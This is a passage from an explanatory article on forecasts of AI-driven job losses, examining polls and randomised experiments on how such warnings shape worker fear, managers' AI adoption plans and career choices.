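| Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will make radiologists unnecessary | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Failed |
| A wave of AI layoffs will hit in 2026 | End of 2026 | Failed, unless December is extraordinary |
| AI will shrink clerical and customer-service work | Usually none | Partly borne out, though some of the decline is older than generative AI |
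| AI will close off entry-level office jobs | Usually none | Partly borne out: fewer openings, but no collapse |
| AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI will displace up to 9% of workers | None, but larger effects after 2027 | Not yet due |

For Amodei's forecast, in the fifth row, to come true, unemployment would now have to rise much faster. To reach 10 per cent by May 2030, the American rate would have to rise by a percentage point every seven months, starting immediately. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs grew by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030. This shortfall is measured against other young workers' jobs, and the sample probably exaggerates it. In an interview quoted by Slashdot, Brynjolfsson, whose study documents the gap,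 said he expects much more capable AI by 2030 and an unemployment rate that "looks unremarkable". He is more worried that companies which stop hiring beginners now will run short of experienced staff later.

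## Do these stories change what people expect and do?

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. The survey, which Pew Research Center (2026) ran in June, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

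General unease about AI grew fastest when news coverage did. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer. News sites were then publishing about six times as many articles about AI as before ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was also new, so people may have become concerned by reading about AI, trying it or talking to friends.

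The overall share of adults who are concerned has barely changed since 2023, but concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among those under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. News that affected everyone alike would not produce that pattern. Young people may follow different media, and payroll records show that they also face weak hiring for entry-level office jobs.

### Why polls about the same fear disagree

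People are much calmer when asked about their own jobs, and their answers depend heavily on the question's wording. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a poll in which Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,531 adults about anyone in their household. The Center Square's *Poll* reports that in the same month, pollsters asked 2,585 registered voters how concerned they were about AI replacing them at work.

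Gallup asks workers how likely technology is to eliminate their job within five years. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives the answers of 23,717 employees in February 2026, and Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* gives the usual share of "very likely" answers. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a December 2025 survey about people's own jobs and their industries.

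| Question, in short | Answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years? | 71% yes | McClain and Park |
| Will AI bring layoffs or fewer workers in your industry? | 60% yes | Boston Fed |
| Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 53% yes | Reuters |
| How concerned are you about AI replacing you at work? | 36% very concerned | The Center Square |
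| How likely is it that technology will eliminate your job within five years? | 18% very or somewhat likely | Kemp |
| The same question | 3–4% very likely | Makridis |
| Are you worried that you will lose your job due to AI? | 10% yes | Boston Fed |
| What is the chance that you will lose your job to generative AI within two years? | 20% on average | Hartley and colleagues |

People are more pessimistic about their industry than about themselves. The Boston Fed's two figures are the best evidence of this because they come from the same survey. The difference isn't necessarily wishful thinking, since both expectations can be right. If AI cut an industry's jobs by 5 per cent, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and 19 in 20 workers could still keep theirs.

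Asking workers whether they are concerned about losing their jobs also measures something different from asking whether they think it likely. A worker with a mortgage may be very concerned about a 5 per cent chance of losing her income, yet truthfully answer that it isn't likely. Answers also depend on the period asked about. In an older poll of more than 1,100 workers, Gallup asked a random half about the next five years and the other half about the next 20. Those asked about 20 years were more worried, and 26 per cent of them thought they were very or somewhat likely to lose their jobs in that time.

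Gallup's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the 20 per cent average. Its question, as Fortune (2026) gives it, covers five years and includes "new technology, automation, robots or AI", so it should produce more alarm than a question about generative AI over two years. Yet only 3 to 4 per cent of workers say they are very likely to lose their job. Both figures can be right because one is an average and the other is a share of workers, as this invented group of 100 workers shows.

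| Workers | Chance they give of losing their job to AI within two years | What they tell Gallup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2% | Unlikely |
| 32 | 25% | Unlikely |
| 14 | 50% | Somewhat likely |
| 4 | 100% | Very likely |

Suppose that, of 100 workers, 50 put their chance of losing their job at 2 per cent, 32 at 25 per cent, 14 at 50 per cent and four at 100 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, but only four workers call the loss very likely and another 14 call it somewhat likely. The 32 workers who see a one-in-four chance account for two-fifths of the average, though they would not call the loss likely. It is realistic for half the workers to see almost no risk. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, 53 per cent of workers who didn't use AI at work, and 40 per cent of those who did, put the chance below 5 per cent.

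The two surveys still don't fit together perfectly. If a worker's risk is 25 per cent over two years and continues at the same rate, it reaches about 51 per cent over five (1 − 0.75^2.5), which is too high to call unlikely. Some of the percentages are probably too high, partly because people often answer 50 when they have no idea.

The 20 per cent figure also looks high compared with expected job losses of every kind. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent on average. At that rate, the chance over two years is about 24 per cent (1 − 0.87²). If people meant both answers literally, they would expect AI to cause most job losses.

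The 20 per cent average is also based on fewer people than the roughly 25,100 surveyed. Before the last round, in March 2026, only people who used AI at work answered this question, so all the answers from non-users come from that round.

### How warnings affect beliefs

Polls can't show whether people got their expectations from the news, but randomised experiments can test it.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060, while a control group got no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that, for the three groups combined, reading a forecast increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal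 basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

The forecast date made little difference to how much people worried. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the forecast for 2060 raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But even if the forecasts had equal true effects, one could reach statistical significance while another narrowly missed it. The safest conclusion is that a warning raised worry a little and that people paid little attention to the date, even though timing is an essential part of a displacement claim.

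In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a larger experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned 11,418 people to read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

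In the group that read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. The optimistic statement lowered these shares by 2.6 and 2.9 points respectively. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. Participants seem to have treated the warning as information about the country, which matches the gap in the polls.

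The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their views on policy. Political news in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, may have weakened the statement's effect. The effect might last longer in people who read about AI every week, but a single article probably has little lasting influence.

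In a smaller randomised experiment with 314 people, *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* found that stories about AI gaining control over humans did increase people's anxiety about AI replacing them at work. The size of the effect depended on how useful participants thought AI was. This doesn't contradict the results from the three countries, since a frightening story can make people more anxious without changing their estimate of the odds. But an experiment with two groups of 157 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it.

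Stories can also change beliefs about one danger without changing beliefs about another. Critics such as Bender and Hanna argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines and opening lines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

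The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. At least in the short term, they did not seem to reduce concern about immediate harms, which include job losses. In one of the three experiments, people seemed to consider those harms less serious after reading about extinction, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger group.

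### A two-minute video for managers

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, from an experiment with about 2,000 American and British managers who help decide whether their workplace uses AI. In November 2025, each manager watched one of three videos lasting about two minutes. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another that it makes them more productive, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

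The video on displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt AI, and their willingness to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary from one person to another. About two in three of these managers scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. The staff numbers they planned for also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, with about 58 per cent of these managers below the neutral group's average.

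Managers who learned that AI can do the work of staff planned to buy less AI and cut fewer jobs, the opposite of what might be expected. Merritt and colleagues attribute the drop in planned AI purchases about equally to managers seeing fewer benefits and more risks in AI. These beliefs did not explain the change in staffing plans, which occurred mainly among American managers. Managers who are unsure what AI will do to their teams may be postponing every large decision.

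If managers act on such plans, warnings about job losses could delay some of those losses, because companies that adopt AI more slowly will take longer to replace anyone with it. But the warnings could also make jobs harder to find, even where AI can't yet do the work, because companies would hire less. Some of the weak hiring of young people could then be due to what managers have heard about AI. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and the video experiment didn't include questions about young recruits in particular.

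The productivity video had no clear effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But among managers whose teams seldom used AI, it increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

All of these are intentions that managers reported minutes after watching a video, in a survey that paid them to take part. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers compared the managers' actual AI purchases and staff numbers a year later.

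### Why the managers reacted more strongly than the public

People's existing beliefs explain much of the difference. Only 13 per cent of the managers expected AI to displace workers and more than half expected it to help workers, so evidence of displacement was news to many. The productivity video mostly matched what they already thought, since over 70 per cent were positive about AI before they watched it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 66 per cent of those who read no statement already expected AI to reduce jobs, so another warning could not change many minds.

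Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that 95 per cent of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI. The control group in an experiment on the effect of AI stories has therefore already seen many of them.

The weak experimental results show that one more story makes little difference to most people, but they don't rule out a large effect from years of stories. Suppose a person's first 50 articles about AI and jobs raise her estimate of the chance of mass job losses from 10 to 40 per cent, and the 51st raises it to 40.5. An experiment that tests only the 51st will find an effect of half a point, even though the first 50 raised her estimate by 30 points.

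The experiments also measured different outcomes. People know a lot about their own jobs, so a general story gives them little reason to change their estimate of their risk. Intentions are easier to change because stating one doesn't commit people to anything. A more personal demonstration may work better. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched AI perform the main task of their occupation. The demonstration affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

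Battiston and colleagues also compared what participants said they would do with what they did. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign an online petition about AI, but only about 3 per cent signed one when they got the link at the end of the survey. Managers may be more likely to follow through on their AI budget plans, because budgeting is part of their job. Still, the petition result is a good reason not to treat the managers' answers as forecasts.

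### The rival explanation: people learn to fear AI by using it

Hartley and colleagues think workers become afraid when they see what AI can do with their own tasks. Workers who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25 per cent on average, compared with 18 per cent for those who didn't. Users' estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use, even among people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation.

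Fear also varied with the type of task. AI users with above-average fear were more likely than the less fearful to use it for programming (17 against 13 per cent) and less likely to use it for writing (34 against 49 per cent). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who get help with a draft experience AI as an assistant, while programmers who watch it write the program see it do the central part of their job. They found no significant rise in layoffs in exposed occupations, so workers' fear is unlikely to come from seeing a wave of layoffs around them.

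But the published questionnaire doesn't ask about news or social media. Heavy users of AI probably also read more about it, and the survey can't separate the effects of using it from those of reading about it. Fear could also lead people to use AI more, to keep up. And an employer that wants to cut costs may push its staff to use AI and also give them good reason to worry.

Even if using AI at work does cause fear, it explains only a small part of the fear. The median user worked with AI for five hours a week, which would add about 1.6 points to their estimate of the risk. People who never used it at work still put their risk at 18 per cent. They must have based that estimate on something else, such as the news, colleagues, their employer or using AI at home.

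The Boston Fed's survey complicates the explanation further. Among workers with some experience of AI, about 6 per cent of those who strongly agreed that it had made them more productive worried about losing their job, as did about 6 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Worry was highest, at 21 per cent, among those who neither agreed nor disagreed. Many of them had handed some tasks to AI without getting much more done.

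The workers who gained most from AI were not the most worried, which suggests that seeing AI work well was not what frightened people. Those workers may feel that they have become more valuable to their employer. But in this survey of about 1,300 people, only 6 per cent of the workers reported the largest gains, so this part of the result depends on fewer than 80 people.

Gallup's data support the link between using AI and fearing job loss, but suggest that employers can weaken it. According to Makridis, in most survey rounds since 2023, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think they would very likely lose their job. The link was much weaker among workers who felt respected or thought their organisation cared about their wellbeing. A manager who explains what AI is for may reassure people more than a hopeful article, though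 workers at well-run firms may also have safer jobs.

### What people do about it

Fear of losing a job can do harm even if it is mistaken. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people spend less when they expect to be laid off, before anything has happened. That research covered layoffs in general, and nobody has yet measured how much less people spend because of AI.

Some evidence links worry about losing a job to technology with how people feel and act at work. Gallup questions the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could compare workers' answers when they thought they might lose their job to technology with their answers when they didn't. When they were worried, they were less engaged in their work by 0.20 standard deviations and more burnt out by 0.18, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

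Comparing people with themselves rules out lasting differences in personality, but not events that affect both fear and behaviour, such as a bad year for the company. It also can't show whether a news story started the worry.

Some people have already changed careers. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) describes a Guardian report of 6 November about American professionals who left office work because they expected AI to hollow it out. One of them, a software engineer who asked to be called Chris, joined a police department. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations to study for a master's degree in comparative literature.

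Fear of future losses was only part of their reasoning. Chris said AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding, and Hsia described burnout. Jim O'Quinn, a Canadian who gave up graphic design in 2023 to become a personal trainer, told The Globe and Mail that AI had already devalued his work. These accounts show how people make such decisions, but not how common they are.

The technology company Adaptavist surveyed 2,500 office workers in five countries and found that a third were "considering leaving" their industry because of AI, according to SecurityBrief UK. The same article later says that this third were "actively looking" to move, which is a much stronger claim. By August 2026, Neal Riley, who works for Adaptavist, was writing about an exodus in *How to address the “white-collar exodus”*. TechRadar introduced his article with the line "AI anxiety is driving skilled workers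 to quit".

People who said they were considering a move were described as quitting, although the survey hadn't counted anyone who quit. Payroll records also don't show young Americans leaving jobs exposed to AI at a higher rate since ChatGPT appeared.

Young people may be choosing different careers because of AI. Stuff reported that British construction and trade firms hired 16.8 per cent more workers born in or after 1997 in the year to January 2026, and linked this to a wish for "AI-proof" jobs. But the rise could also come from growth in the industry, or from more of that generation reaching working age each year. To show that AI was the reason, researchers would need to find that young people's share of new recruits rose, and that it rose most where they could have taken office jobs instead.

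Degree choices are also changing, though the cause is unclear. In autumn 2025, about six in ten of the university computing departments that answered a survey by the Computing Research Association, a North American body, reported fewer undergraduates than the year before. Students may have believed predictions that AI would replace programmers, seen recent graduates struggling to find work, or switched to new AI degrees that some universities count separately. The timing fits all three explanations. Researchers could better test the effect of predictions by randomly giving school-leavers different forecasts for an occupation and then tracking what they apply to study.

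After Hinton's forecast about radiologists, researchers asked medical students whether AI had discouraged them from choosing radiology. Bo Gong and colleagues published a Canadian survey of 322 students in 2019. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI. Cherry Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British medical students in 2020, and 49 per cent said AI made them less likely to choose radiology.

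These responses are much closer to real career decisions than a general poll, but they are still stated intentions, and some of the students had probably never planned to become radiologists. American hospitals kept filling nearly all their radiology training posts, but the warning may still have had an effect, because when more students apply than there are places, a scare can drive some away without reducing the number who train. Any students it put off would have missed a profession that later had a staff shortage and rising pay.
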